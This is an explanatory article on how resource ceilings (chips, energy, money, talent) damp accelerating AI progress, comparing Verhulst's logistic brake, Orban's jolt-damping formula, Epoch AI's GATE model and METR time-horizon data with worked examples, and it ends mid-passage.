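# How resource limits slow accelerating technological growth

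## What does it mean for a resource limit to slow an accelerating technology?

A resource limit is the maximum amount of an input, such as chips, electricity, money or skilled labour, that a technology's developers can obtain at a given time. Progress that depends on using more of that input every year slows as use nears the limit. Demographers worked out the basic mathematics of this slowdown for human populations in the 1830s. How limits slow growth is now also a question for artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers have raised their use of computing power several-fold a year. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposed a formula for how such limits would damp AI's acceleration.

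### Level, rate and acceleration

Suppose a technology's capability C, on whatever performance measure a forecaster has chosen, starts at 10 and follows one of three paths.

| Year | Linear (adds 10 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Superexponential (×2, then ×3, ×4, ×5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 240 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 1,200 |

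The numbers in the cells are levels. The rate of change is the gap between one row and the next, which stays at 10 on the linear path and grows from 10 to 20, 40 and 80 on the exponential path. Acceleration is the change in that gap. In calculus, the rate is the first derivative of C and acceleration is the second. The third derivative, which Orban calls the jolt, measures how acceleration changes.

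The relative growth rate is the year's gain divided by the level at the start of the year. On the linear path it falls from 100 per cent to 50, 33 and 25. On the exponential path it stays at 100 per cent, and on the superexponential path it climbs from 100 to 400. The doubling time stays constant if the relative rate does, and shrinks if the rate rises. It equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The continuous growth rate is then the natural logarithm of 3.3, or 1.19, so the stock doubles about every 0.58 years, or seven months.

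Ordinary exponential growth accelerates, and its acceleration keeps increasing, so an accelerating technology isn't necessarily growing superexponentially. Orban defines "superexponential" as growth with a positive third derivative, which includes every ordinary exponential, though he grants that a positive third derivative does not guarantee shrinking doubling times. In the more usual sense, growth is superexponential only if its relative rate rises. The relative rate also shows whether a resource limit has begun to slow growth, whereas yearly gains can keep increasing long after the relative rate has started to fall.

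### Verhulst's equation

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the simplest model of growth with an upper limit in 1838. Thomas Malthus had argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically, doubling about every 25 years. Verhulst accepted this where land was plentiful, but doubted that it held in old European countries, where farmers had long since taken the fertile land. In a partial translation on a UMBC mathematics course page, *Population dynamics of a single species* (2017), he reasons that extra work on a field already under cultivation adds little to its yield, so the size and fertility of the country limit its population.

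Let P be the population and r the relative growth rate it would have if land were unlimited. Unchecked growth is then

dP/dt = rP,

which means that the gain at any moment is proportional to the number of people already there. Now let K be the most people the land can feed. The share of the ceiling in use is P/K, and the share still free is 1 − P/K. Verhulst's brake amounts to multiplying r by the free share:

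(1/P) · dP/dt = r(1 − P/K).

The left-hand side is the relative growth rate. It is almost equal to r when the population is tiny, and it reaches zero when P equals K. Plotted against time, the population traces the S-shaped logistic curve. With r at 40 per cent a year and a ceiling of 1,000 units, the equation gives these values:

| Level | Share of ceiling in use | Relative growth rate | Units added per year, at that moment |
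|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 39.6% | 4 |
| 500 | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| 900 | 90% | 4% | 36 |

Under logistic growth, yearly gains peak when the technology reaches half its ceiling. Someone who tracks only those gains sees acceleration until that point, even though the relative growth rate has by then fallen to half its initial value.

Verhulst wrote the equation as dp/dt = mp − np², which is the same thing with r = m and K = m/n. He had no particular evidence for the squared term. Delmas (2004) recounts in *Pierre-François Verhulst et la loi logistique de la population* that he tried four braking terms, based on the square, cube, fourth power and logarithm of the population, and kept the simplest because all four gave similar results. Delmas also reconstructs the figures for France, with an unchecked growth rate of 3.14 per cent a year and a ceiling of about 38.6 million people. France had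 some 30 million inhabitants in 1817, or 78 per cent of that ceiling, so the equation gives a growth rate of only 0.7 per cent a year.

Verhulst later estimated a ceiling of 9.4 million for Belgium's population. It had passed 10.1 million by 1994, according to the University of St Andrews biography *Pierre François Verhulst*, which attributes the excess to immigration. A ceiling fitted to past growth is reliable only if nothing later changes that ceiling. Other scholars ignored Verhulst's equation for decades, and *Verhulst and the logistic equation (1838)* (Bacaër, 2011) dates its rediscovery to the 1920s.

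### From populations to technologies

In Verhulst's model one number does two jobs. People are what grows, and a head count also tells you how much of the land's food is in use. A technology needs two separate quantities: its capability C, and its current use of a resource, R. The ceiling on the resource is Rmax, and the ratio R/Rmax is its utilisation. (Orban's formula multiplies the potential jolt in C by the free share of the resource, 1 − R/Rmax.)

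There may be many steps between a resource and the capability it helps produce. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, treats AI capability as the output of a stack. Developers produce a trained model from data, algorithms and compute (the computation that AI systems use, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Compute comes from chips, chips come from logic, memory and packaging, and the data centres that house them run on electricity. Elasticity measures how strongly one step responds to another, as the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in an input. If capability had an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to compute, ten per cent more compute would produce roughly five per cent more capability.

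Utilisation can differ widely between parts of the same product. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the growth of AI video, the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity in 2025 and about 90 per cent of its high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. With a brake of Verhulst's form, growth would run at 10 per cent of its potential rate if packaging set the limit, and at 88 per cent if logic dies did. A single utilisation figure for "chips" therefore depends heavily on which component is assumed to set the limit.

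It also matters whether the limit falls on a stock or a flow. Installed chips are a stock, because last year's purchases are still there this year. Chip production per year is a flow, and so is electricity, which a data centre has to draw continuously. If factories can deliver at most 10 units of chips a year, the installed stock still grows, from 10 to 20 to 30, but at a falling relative rate, and it levels off once old chips are retired as fast as new ones arrive. A cap on electricity works more directly, because it limits how many chips can run at once, however many the owner has bought.

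A resource can limit either the level of use or how fast use can expand. In Verhulst's model, the slowdown depends on the level. His former teacher, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet, had instead supposed that resistance to population growth rises with the square of the rate at which the population tends to grow, much as air resists a moving body. Quetelet never turned the idea into a working equation, but industry does face limits on speed, because lead times, the delays between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it, run to years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years as the typical time to build a chip factory, but it considers chip production unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided that investment holds up.

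A limit on how fast capacity can grow eventually limits how fast use can grow. Suppose use of a resource starts at 20 units and doubles every year, while capacity starts at 100 units and grows by 30 per cent a year. After three years, use is 160 units and capacity is about 220. In the fourth year, demand would reach 320, but capacity would be only about 286. From then on, use can grow by only 30 per cent a year, less than a third of its earlier rate, even though capacity is still growing.

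The four resources that matter most for AI are compute, energy, money and talent. A shortage of compute means smaller training runs and fewer experiments on new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that such experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A shortage of energy leaves chips idle or keeps companies from installing them. A shortage of money delays the next, more expensive generation of models and the data centres to train it. A shortage of talent leaves fewer people to think of new methods and judge which experiments deserve compute. These limits are linked, because money buys the other three resources and compute is useless without energy. Cunningham and colleagues also count data as a possible bottleneck, though they cite work arguing that most algorithmic progress gets more out of existing data.

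### Effective compute

Developers can also get more out of the compute they already have, because better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers combine hardware growth and algorithmic progress in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, defines it as the increase in training compute that would have been needed to match a given performance without the algorithmic improvements. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used an early version, which compared the compute needed to train models in 2018 with the compute needed to scale up 2012 designs to the same ability.

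Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its two factors add. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months, which makes algorithms nearly three times as efficient each year. Other estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues reach tenfold a year when they cover the whole process of building a model, so the figure is far from settled. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute then grows about twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings. If compute growth fell to one doubling a year, about half its former pace, while algorithms improved as before, effective compute would still double 2.6 times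 a year, a little over a quarter slower than before.

That calculation assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace whatever happens to compute, and Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt it. They trained small language models using the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, which takes more compute with either design. The algorithmic gain therefore grew with the scale of training, so a developer whose compute stopped growing would miss part of it. Their largest models had only about 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about modern systems rest on a long extrapolation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute as a useful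 simplification but lists the same dependence on scale among its weaknesses, along with the possibility that algorithms reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they extend the frontier of what AI can do.

A resource limit slows AI progress more if algorithmic progress depends heavily on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the extreme case, in which experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, an assumption they call contestable. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure,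 forecasts a milder slowdown from limits on compute, which more investment in algorithms would partly offset.

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute is constant, so each doubling of compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. That factor would shrink if the technique were becoming less effective. Progress can slow because the inputs stop growing fast enough, even if the technique still works.

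## How does the proposed damping formula work?

Orban's formula expresses this kind of slowdown as a single multiplication. It is part of what he calls the Jolting Technologies Hypothesis, the conjecture that the acceleration of AI capabilities is itself increasing. He attributes this increase to the shrinking time between having an idea and acting on it, and to improvements in AI that help produce further improvements. Orban has used the word "jolt" since at least 2019, when he explained it on his podcast with the example of a rocket. A rocket with its engines at full power gets lighter as it burns propellant, so its acceleration rises.

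### The formula

In section 2.4 of *Jolting Technologies*, Orban divides the third derivative of capability by capability itself:

J = C'''/C.

Dividing by C makes J a relative measure, so a technology at level 10 and another at level 1,000 can have the same J, just as they can have the same relative growth rate. He then multiplies J by the free share of the resource:

effective J = J(1 − R/Rmax).

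J on the right-hand side is the jolt the technology would have if the resource were unlimited. R is current use of the resource, Rmax is the ceiling on that use, and the term in brackets is the damping factor. If developers use 80 of the 100 units that exist, the factor is 0.2, and the technology's actual jolt is a fifth of J.

A technology that grows exponentially and doubles every year has a continuous growth rate g of 0.693. Each differentiation multiplies an exponential by g, so C' = gC, C'' = g²C and C''' = g³C. J is therefore g³, or about 0.33.

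### Damping the jolt or damping the growth rate

Verhulst applied his damping factor to the relative growth rate, and most mathematical models of AI progress also work with the first derivative. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI that improves itself, describes the common approach as an equation that relates how fast capability grows to its current level. Orban applies damping to the third derivative, so the same factor slows growth much less.

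For the technology that doubles every year, with utilisation held at 80 per cent, Orban's rule gives C''' = 0.2g³C. This equation has a solution that grows exponentially at a new rate q, where q³ = 0.2g³. The new rate is therefore the old one multiplied by the cube root of 0.2, which is 0.585. Growth settles at 0.405 a year, or a factor of about 1.5, and the doubling time is about 1.7 years. If the factor of 0.2 multiplied the growth rate directly, growth would be 0.139 a year, or a factor of about 1.15, and the doubling time would be five years.

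Orban's brake also takes time to work. If utilisation jumps to 80 per cent at year 0 and stays there, capability follows these paths from a starting level of 1:

| Year | No damping | Damped third derivative | Damped growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.48 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 32 | 14.1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 108 | 4 |

Damping the third derivative makes almost no difference in the first year. The technology keeps its existing speed and acceleration, and a smaller third derivative changes the acceleration only gradually, which in turn gradually changes the speed. After ten years, the two damped paths differ by a factor of 27, although both use the same damping formula and 80 per cent utilisation.

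At full utilisation the factor is zero, which stops growth altogether under the ordinary logistic but only makes C''' = 0 under Orban's rule. Acceleration then stops changing, and capability keeps growing with whatever acceleration it had when the resource ran out. Suppose the technology is at level 100 at that point, gaining 69 units a year, and the gain itself is increasing by 48 units a year. Ten years later it stands at about 3,200, and it never levels off. The limit does slow its continuous growth rate, which drops from 69 per cent a year to 17 over those ten years.

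At full utilisation, Orban's rule preserves the acceleration from the last moment before the ceiling, which depends on how fast the technology was moving at that moment. Some growth at this stage is quite plausible, because a developer who can't get any more chips can still find better algorithms for the ones already installed. But the rule doesn't derive the remaining growth from algorithms or anything else a developer does. His rocket behaves differently, since its engines stop pushing once the propellant is gone.

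### When the brake takes hold

Utilisation rarely stays constant. Suppose use of the resource doubles every year under a fixed ceiling, and capability would also double every year if nothing held it back. The table covers the last three doublings. Its two right-hand columns give the relative growth rate of capability as a share of the undamped rate.

| Doublings left before the ceiling | Utilisation | Damping factor | Growth rate, damped third derivative | Growth rate, damped directly |
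|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.875 | 98% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.75 | 96% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 93% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 85% | 0% |

The damping factor falls slowly at first and then very fast, because the last doubling uses up half the resource. If use doubles every year, half the resource is still free a year before it runs out. The same pattern holds for any steady doubling under a fixed limit, whichever derivative the factor multiplies.

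When the last unit of the resource goes into use, growth under Orban's rule is still at 85 per cent of its undamped rate, and capability is about 14 per cent below the path it would have followed without a limit. If the growth rate were damped directly, capability would be 63 per cent below that path. A forecaster who trusted Orban's rule and watched only capability would therefore get very little warning of the slowdown. Most of it would come after the ceiling, as constant acceleration adds less and less in proportion to what is already there.

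### What the formula leaves out

The last table needed an assumption about how R grows, and Orban gives no law for that. Without one, the formula converts a known level of utilisation into a damping factor but doesn't produce a forecast.

Verhulst avoided the problem because people were both what grew and what used up the land. One could apply the same idea to Orban's rule by assuming that resource use rises in proportion to capability, so that R/Rmax equals C/K, where K is the level of capability at which the resource is fully used. Capability is then still accelerating when it reaches K, so it overshoots. The third derivative turns negative, but undoing the accumulated acceleration and speed takes time. Capability climbs to more than twice K, then falls below zero, which makes no sense. Damping the growth rate instead brings the same technology smoothly to rest at K. Orban's rule can only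 work if something else in the model keeps resource use below its ceiling.

The formula also accounts for only one resource. For AI chips in 2025, the damping factor would be 0.10 for advanced packaging and 0.88 for logic dies. A forecaster could use the smaller factor, assuming that the scarcest resource limits growth. Multiplying the two gives a similar result, 0.088, but averaging them gives 0.49. The choice depends on whether more of one resource can make up for a shortage of another. Plentiful logic dies can't make up for scarce packaging, but more money can sometimes make up for less talent.

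Orban gives no way to measure Rmax, the resource ceiling. Suppose developers use 40 units of a resource. If the ceiling is 50, the factor is 0.2. If it is 100, the factor is 0.6, and long-run growth under Orban's rule is about 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold. The estimate has much less effect on the date the resource runs out. If use doubles every year, doubling the ceiling delays that date by only one year. So an uncertain estimate of the ceiling can still give a rough date, even when it is little help in judging how strongly the limit is slowing progress today.

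Capability data alone can't show whether a resource limit is slowing growth either, because the formula multiplies the potential jolt J by the damping factor, and only the product can be observed. If the observed jolt falls, the resource may be running short, or J itself may have dropped because the current technique is wearing out. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need figures for R and Rmax from a source other than the capability data.

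Orban lists the effect of resource constraints on jolting among the topics for further theoretical work. He also conjectures that very capable AI might overcome the damping, which would make Rmax depend on C.

### What a positive third derivative shows

Orban's criterion for jolting, a positive third derivative, is a weak test because ordinary exponential growth meets it, and so do some technologies that are close to their limits.

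The logistic curve shows why. Write x for the share of the ceiling already used and r for the initial growth rate. Differentiating Verhulst's equation twice more gives a third derivative proportional to

r³x(1 − x)(1 − 6x + 6x²).

The first three terms are positive between zero and the ceiling, so the sign of the third derivative depends on the last bracket. It is positive when x is below about 21 per cent of the ceiling, negative from there to about 79 per cent, and positive again above that. The curve still looks much like an exponential in the early stretch. The third derivative is also positive in the late stretch because growth is slowing down, but less and less sharply. A technology at 90 per cent of its ceiling would therefore pass the test. A positive third derivative on its own shows neither that growth is superexponential in the usual sense nor that saturation is far away.

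Damping under Orban's own formula doesn't change the sign of the jolt either. The damping factor stays above zero until the resource is completely used up, so a technology with a positive potential jolt keeps a positive observed jolt at 10, 50 or 99 per cent utilisation. Someone who tests only for the sign therefore cannot tell whether a resource limit is damping the jolt.

Orban also gives a dimensionless measure, which is more useful:

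C''' · C / (C' · C'').

The measure is dimensionless, so its value does not depend on whether time is counted in months or years, or capability in minutes or hours. The expression is easier to read as a ratio of two relative growth rates, C'''/C'' for acceleration and C'/C for capability. For an exponential, the two rates are equal, so the measure is 1.

A simple hyperbola, C = 1/(T − t), grows towards infinity as t approaches a finite date T. If T is ten years away, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. The relative growth rate of its acceleration is three times that of its level, so the measure is 3.

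| Curve | Sign of third derivative | Dimensionless measure |
|---|---|---|
| Constant acceleration from rest | zero | 0 |
| Logistic at 10% of its ceiling | positive | 0.64 |
| Logistic at 30% of its ceiling | negative | −0.93 |
| Logistic at 90% of its ceiling | positive | −5.75 |
| Exponential | positive | 1 |
| Simple hyperbola | positive | 3 |

A logistic curve at 10 per cent of its ceiling has a positive third derivative, but its measure is already well below 1. A value above 1 means that acceleration is growing proportionally faster than capability, which is much closer to what most people mean by superexponential growth than a positive third derivative is.

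The measure does not detect steady constraints, though. In the example with utilisation at 80 per cent, it drops from 1 to 0.2 when the limit takes effect, then returns to 1 once growth settles into a slower exponential. A technology that has faced a constant shortage for years would therefore get the same value as one that has never had a shortage.

All of these tests also depend on the forecaster's choice of scale for C. Suppose the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete doubles every year. The third derivative of that length is positive, but the logarithm of the length rises in a straight line, so its third derivative is zero. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one scale over the other. In Orban's earlier writing, even the choice of quantity varied. In a February 2020 blog post, Orban used the growth of the computing infrastructure available for AI, which had expanded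 more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, as an example of jolting. In the damping formula, computing power would be a resource, R, and its rapid growth would bring the ceiling closer.

### The evidence

The evidence in *Jolting Technologies* comes from Monte Carlo simulation, which tests a method on many artificial data sets containing random noise. Because the researcher generates the data, he knows which series contain a jolt. Orban's detector found 95 per cent of the jolts when noise was low and 85 per cent when it was high. False positives, series flagged despite having no jolt, rose from 5 to 15 per cent.

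At those rates, the reliability of an alarm depends on how common jolts are. If half of all technologies jolt, 85 per cent of the detector's alarms in noisy data are correct. If only one in ten does, the share falls to 39 per cent, because the 15 per cent false-alarm rate then applies to a much larger group of technologies without jolts. The simulations show that the method can find a jolt in data built to contain one, but not that AI has one. Orban writes that empirical validation still awaits suitable data collected over time.

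Suitable data are hard to get because third derivatives magnify errors. For example, yearly measurements of 10, 20, 40 and 80 show gains of 10, 20 and 40. Those gains increase by 10 and then by 20, and the difference between the two increases, 10, is a rough third derivative. If each measurement has an independent error of 5 per cent, the typical error in that third derivative is about 8, nearly as large as the estimate itself. Longer series and smoothing help, but errors in AI measurement are usually far above 5 per cent.

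A week after posting the paper, Orban (2025) announced on his blog that events had confirmed the hypothesis "in real-time". He cited METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and wrote that its doubling time for task length had dropped from seven months to four. Much of that apparent drop is a difference between sets of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that the seven-month figure described software and research tasks from 2019 to 2025. The four-month figure is the median across nine existing benchmarks, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months, according to a METR thread that Orban reproduced.

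The same material contained better evidence of a speed-up. METR thought that the doubling time on its tasks might have shortened to four months in 2024, and found that growth was exponential or slightly faster in every domain it examined, though it called the individual estimates fairly noisy. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Superexponential growth in the strict sense would produce shrinking doubling times, so these figures are stronger evidence for it than a positive third derivative would be.

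They are still fragile. The estimate for the period since 2023 had been 165 days with the older tasks, and METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Its estimate for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds that the point of fastest growth has already passed. The paper presents this as a sign of how fragile the exponential forecasts are and makes no firm forecast of its own.

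METR's doubling times don't test the resource term, however they are read, because they measure C and not R or Rmax. If growth sped up, under Orban's formula the cause could be a rise in the potential jolt, a rise in the free share of the resource, or a rise in the first that outweighed a fall in the second. A proper test would track capability, resource use and an independently measured ceiling over several years, and check whether J falls in proportion to the free share of the resource. It would also have to compare that fit with the fit of a formula that damps the growth rate instead, which predicts a much earlier slowdown.

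Orban's later work doesn't include such a test. His project page, *Research & Code Repository*, describes the code as empirical studies in support of the hypothesis, a stronger description than the paper gives. It lists the simulations, an application of the detector to AgentBench (a benchmark for AI agents), and a toy model of how governments respond to accelerating technology, but no component for resource limits. As of April 2026, his blog had no post on jolting newer than the July 2025 claim of confirmation.

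*Civilizational Metamaterials* (Orban, June 2026) cites the earlier paper to support the claim that empirical analysis of AI benchmarks suggests superexponential growth, although the earlier paper had left that question open. The new paper deals with a scarce resource, the human capacity to check what AI systems produce. AI systems generate decisions faster than people can verify them, and institutions may respond by putting off decisions altogether. In one example, a regulator that used to spend about 40 hours on each of 200 permit applications a year now receives 2,000. At the old standard, the work would grow from 8,000 hours to 80,000, with no additional staff. Orban models how errors spread through such institutions, but does not model how the shortage of checkers would feed back into the growth of AI capability or use the factor 1 − R/Rmax.

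## How else can a resource ceiling be modelled?

The damping factor in Orban's formula depends only on the share of a fixed ceiling already in use. Other modellers have measured the distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, limited the speed of expansion, let the ceiling move, or tracked several resources together. These choices determine when a slowdown begins and whether growth ever stops.

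### Ceilings measured in orders of magnitude

*GATE*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has ceilings on how efficient hardware and software can become. Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations a year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform. Software efficiency, S, starts at 1 and rises as better algorithms make each operation go further. Each grows at a potential rate that depends on research spending, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. For hardware the factor is

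Λ = (log Hmax − log H) / (log Hmax − log H(0)),

where H(0) is efficiency at the start of the simulation and Hmax is the highest level the technology can reach. The software factor has the same form. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Λ is the number of orders of magnitude still to climb, divided by the number there were at the start.

Suppose efficiency starts six orders of magnitude below its ceiling. After it rises by three orders of magnitude, Λ is 0.5 and growth runs at half its potential rate. Efficiency is still only a thousandth of its ceiling, so a factor of the form 1 − R/Rmax would be 0.999. The table shows both factors for a technology that would double every year if it had no limit.

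| Share of ceiling reached | Λ | Year reached with Λ | 1 − R/Rmax | Year reached with 1 − R/Rmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.83 | 3.6 | 0.99999 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 13.8 | 0.999 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 16.8 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 59.6 | 0.5 | 19.9 |

With the logarithmic factor, growth starts to slow at once, and the technology takes about 60 years to reach half its ceiling. With Verhulst's factor it takes 20 years, and nearly all the slowing up to that point happens in the last few years. The logarithmic factor produces a Gompertz curve. In this example, the remaining gap to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, shrinks by about 5 per cent each year. Yearly gains are largest when the technology reaches 37 per cent of its ceiling, compared with 50 per cent on Verhulst's logistic curve.

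A logarithmic ceiling makes sense if each tenfold improvement is harder to find than the one before. It makes less sense for a factory's output or a power grid, where the second 1 per cent of the supply is about as easy to obtain as the first. Epoch AI's efficiency ceilings are limits of particular techniques, today's type of microprocessor and deep learning, though a modeller could apply the same factor to a resource.

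*GATE* bases its hardware ceiling on physics and the price of electricity. Epoch AI takes 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule as the best that current chip technology could achieve, assumes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper, and spreads the cost of a chip over ten years. This gives a ceiling of 10²³ operations a year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the starting value, with a range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. The efficiency limit is for 4-bit arithmetic, which has very low precision. For 16-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI puts the limit at about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which would lower the ceiling by more than a factor of ten.

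The software ceiling is much less certain, and *GATE* describes it as highly speculative. One estimate of the possible improvement is ten orders of magnitude, which is the gap between the computation used to train a leading image classifier and a rough theoretical minimum. Another is twelve, based on comparing a human's first 30 years of brain activity with an estimate of the computation needed to train human-level AI. Extending the past decade's progress gives only four. The default ceiling is a 10,000-fold improvement in the parameter table but 100,000-fold in the accompanying text, and the permitted range is 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

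That range has a large effect early on. After a tenfold gain in software efficiency, Λ is 0.41 if the ceiling is 50 and 0.88 if it is 100 million. With 1 − R/Rmax, the factors would be 0.8 and almost exactly 1.

Λ also equals 1 at the start of every simulation, however close the ceiling is. If a limit was already slowing progress in 2025, that slowdown would therefore be included in the potential growth rate, which Epoch AI estimates from recent trends, rather than in Λ.

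### Limits on the speed of expansion

A resource can be plentiful and still be expensive to obtain quickly. *GATE* represents this with adjustment costs, extra spending that rises with the speed of expansion. Its equation 7 gives the total cost of adding compute. Dividing that by what the same compute would cost at the base price gives

unit cost / base price = ((1 + z)^χ − 1) / (χz).

Here z, the scaled expansion rate, is new compute per year as a share of the existing stock, multiplied by an adjustment timescale, which the model sets at two years. The exponent χ determines how steeply costs rise. If χ is 3 and z is 1, the ratio is (2³ − 1)/3, or about 2.3.

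| z | New compute per year, as a share of the stock | Unit cost, χ = 3 | Unit cost, χ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 150% | 7 | 21 |

These prices are averages over everything bought that year, and the last unit costs more than the average. With an exponent of 3, the last unit costs 4 times the base price when z is 1 and 16 times when z is 3. Tripling the expansion rate from 1 to 3 also triples the average price, so a buyer spends nine times as much.

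Adjustment costs slow growth whenever expansion is fast, even if the resource is nowhere near its physical limit. A buyer who waits pays less, and there is no level at which expansion has to stop. This is a monetary version of Quetelet's idea that resistance depends on the speed of growth.

The numbers in *GATE* are rough. Epoch AI based the two-year timescale on a study of 635 chip factory projects, but the exponent for chips is an assumption. The model uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital such as machinery, based on earlier studies. Epoch AI assumed that chips were harder to scale up, so it chose a default of 4 for them, with a range from 3 to 5.

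The default looks too steep for the AI industry of recent years. The stock of AI chips has been growing at a continuous rate of 1.19 a year. Replacing the 30 per cent that wears out each year brings gross additions to 1.49 times the stock, and doubling that for the two-year timescale gives a z of about 3. At that z, the default price is 21 times the base price. The base is a leading AI chip at about $40,000, so the chip would cost over $800,000, far more than anyone has been paying. The equation is more useful for showing how costs rise with speed than for predicting prices.

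*GATE* bases its 30 per cent depreciation rate on the failure record of 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer, which lasted 2.8 years on average. Replacement chips installed in 2017 often lasted longer, so the 30 per cent rate may be too high for hardware failure alone. However, newer chips also make old ones uneconomic before they break.

If factories deliver 10 units of compute a year and 30 per cent of the stock wears out each year, the stock has a ceiling of 33 units. Growth slows long before the stock reaches that ceiling. A stock of 10 units grows by 70 per cent a year, a stock of 20 by 20 per cent, and a stock of 30 by only 3 per cent.

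Better chip designs raise that ceiling by letting the same spending buy more compute each year. The effect is gradual because only new chips benefit, whereas better algorithms make all existing chips more useful as soon as developers adopt them.

### A cap on usable compute

Computation turns electricity into heat, and the Earth can't shed unlimited amounts of heat without warming. *GATE* therefore distinguishes the installed stock, Q, from the part that people can use:

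usable compute = Q / (Q/CL + 1).

CL is the most computation the planet could sustain, by default 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. Epoch AI calculated this default by multiplying the best possible energy efficiency by 1 per cent of the heat the Earth radiates. Almost all the hardware is usable when Q is far below CL, but only half is usable when Q equals CL. If Q rises to nine times CL, usable compute reaches 90 per cent of the cap, and further hardware adds almost nothing.

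This equation is Verhulst's brake in another form, because the growth rate of usable compute equals the growth rate of Q multiplied by 1 − (usable compute)/CL. If installed hardware grows exponentially, usable compute follows an exact logistic curve. The cap makes little difference until Q is within about a factor of ten of CL.

*GATE* starts with about 10²⁸ operations a year available for running AI, ten orders of magnitude below the cap, CL. If that stock grew 3.3-fold every year, it would reach CL in about 20 years. The date is not very sensitive to CL. The stock would reach the lowest value that Epoch AI considers plausible, based on today's world energy use, in 13 years, and the highest, nearly six million times larger, in 26.

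### How much time does a higher ceiling buy?

If use grows at a continuous rate g under a fixed ceiling, and nothing slows it beforehand, it reaches the ceiling after

t = ln(Rmax/R) / g

years. The ceiling appears inside a logarithm, so multiplying it by ten always adds the same amount of time, whatever its size. If use grows fourfold a year, g is 1.386, and a tenfold higher ceiling lasts 2.303/1.386, or 1.7 years longer. A hundredfold higher ceiling lasts 3.3 years longer. Halving the growth rate doubles the whole waiting time, so for a distant ceiling slower growth buys far more time than extra supply does.

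Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the formula to energy. If world energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. By their rounded figures, capturing the Sun's entire output would allow another 133 years of growth after that. At 1 per cent a year, energy use would reach the heat limit in 1,000 years and the Sun's entire output in 3,000.

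The dates aren't forecasts, because Nachtrieb and Smith apply 15 per cent growth to all energy use from the start. That is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, which they put at 1.5 per cent of the world total in 2024. They also hold the growth rate constant, though they acknowledge that rising electricity prices would slow AI's expansion. Despite these objections, the date of exhaustion still depends on the logarithm of the resource's size, so changing the growth rate affects it much more than changing the size does.

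### Ceilings that move

Factories and power stations add capacity every year, so for most resources the ceiling rises. Suppose use would grow at rate g if supply were unlimited, Verhulst's factor slows it, and the ceiling itself grows at rate h. Use then grows at g(1 − R/Rmax). Utilisation rises as long as use grows faster than the ceiling, and it stops changing when the two rates are equal:

g(1 − R/Rmax) = h, so R/Rmax = 1 − h/g.

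From then on, use and the ceiling both grow at h. If use could grow fourfold a year and the ceiling rises 1.5-fold, g is 1.386 and h is 0.405. Utilisation settles at 1 − 0.405/1.386, or 71 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, the path looks like this:

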